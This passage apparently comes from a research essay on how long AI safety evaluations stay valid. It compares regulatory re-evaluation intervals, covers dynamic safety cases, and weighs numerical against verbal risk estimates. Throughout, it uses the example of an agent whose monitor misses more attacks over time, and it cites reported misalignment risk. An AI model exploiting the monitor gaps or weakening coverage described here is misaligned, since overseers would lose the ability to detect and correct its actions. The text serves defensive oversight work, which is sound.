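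| EU Code of Practice (2025 text) | Six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions | Reasonable grounds to believe that the justification no longer holds | A reasonable time, or before release if the developer changed the model deliberately |
| SB 53 (2025 text) | One year for the safety framework, and three months for summaries of internal risk unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Before or at release |

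None of these documents derives its interval from a measured rate of change, and the hazard in the running example grows 7.7-fold in a year.

One of the EU Code's exceptions lets a developer skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. But the hazard in the example grew because of a larger workload, better attacks and a weaker monitor, none of which requires a change in the model. The Code partly covers this because it also requires an update when the way people use a model changes materially, so a developer who tracked use carefully would still have to report.

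These rules apply to companies that develop models. A firm that builds its own agent on a rented model has to set its own re-evaluation dates, because the developer's reports can't show that the firm's monitor has stopped checking half of the agent's work.

### Dynamic safety cases

A safety case normally supports a decision at one moment. In 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed *dynamic safety cases*, mainly for aviation. The idea is to keep comparing the argument with operational data and revise it when the two disagree. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues adapted this idea using methods from self-driving cars. They link claims in the argument to indicators with thresholds. When an indicator crosses its threshold, partly automated software identifies the affected claims so that people can review them without rewriting the whole case.

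For the example agent, the claim "the monitor stops at least 90% of attempts" could depend on the monthly result of seeded tests, and the claim "the agent has at most 1,500 opportunities a month" on the agent's logs. One advantage over a single expiry date is that a failed coverage check needn't invalidate the evidence about attackers. The hypothetical safety case by Clymer and colleagues works partly like this, since its red team continues throughout deployment.

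Separate thresholds for each indicator can miss a combined change. Suppose each indicator triggers a review when its parameter has risen by 50%. In the drifting example, the workload reaches this threshold first, after 5.1 months, but by then the hazard has already grown 2.4-fold. The operator should also set a threshold for the hazard itself and recalculate the hazard whenever an indicator changes.

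Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated their system on a template for a safety case about cyberattacks, which shows how the parts fit together but not whether the thresholds would give warning in time. They also stress that the original argument has to be correct. For example, indicators would have revealed the gap in Anthropic's classifiers only if somebody had made coverage a claim with its own indicator.

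### Do the numbers give false precision?

All these dates come from numbers nobody has measured, which is a serious weakness. If the hazard changes randomly with a monthly standard deviation of 0.3, the estimate expires in two months. With 0.15 it would last nearly eight months, and with 0.6 only 15 days. No published data on deployed agents shows which is right. A manager who sees "40.7%" from a simulation with 10,000 paths may not realise that the figure depends on a guess.

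Anthropic's experience gives the objection some support. Its first policy required a safety margin that allowed for a sixfold increase in effective compute. In 2024 the company dropped that figure because it couldn't predict such margins confidently with its techniques. It now says its risk reports "quantify risk", but the summary in its February *Risk Report* (2026) describes risk in phrases such as "very low but not negligible" and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

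But whether a rating in words stays correct also depends on how fast the hazard changes. Suppose "very low" covers a tenfold range of hazards and the true hazard starts in the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale. If the rating has to hold for seven months, from one coverage date until the next report, the hazard must grow by less than about 16% a month, continuously compounded. Anthropic has not said how wide its categories are, so outsiders cannot calculate how much growth its ratings allow.

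Probabilities expressed in words are also hard to combine. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader who takes these to mean 1% and 60% would calculate a 0.4% chance of unmitigated misalignment, while one who takes them to mean 5% and 55% would get more than 2%. These estimates differ by a factor of more than five, even though both readers could agree with every sentence in the report.

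Some of the numerical results are also more reliable than the estimates behind them. The least certain input is usually the starting attempt rate, but the time until the hazard doubles doesn't depend on it. A hazard that grows continuously at 17% a month doubles in 4.1 months whether it starts at 0.001 or 0.1. The advice to sample the workload and the miss rate jointly, or to freeze the workload when an evaluation is late, doesn't depend on the starting hazard either. The absolute risk does depend on it, so a simulated risk figure is weak evidence that an agent is safe enough.

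A numerical forecast also lets the evaluator check the assumptions behind it. If the evaluator predicts a miss rate between 4% and 9% on next quarter's seeded tests and the measured rate is 14%, the assumed drift was probably too small and the next expiry date should be earlier. A forecast of "very low" is too vague to check this way. The evaluator can limit the false precision by rounding the risk to "about 40%", stating the assumed drift beside it, and giving the expiry date that would follow if the drift were twice as large.
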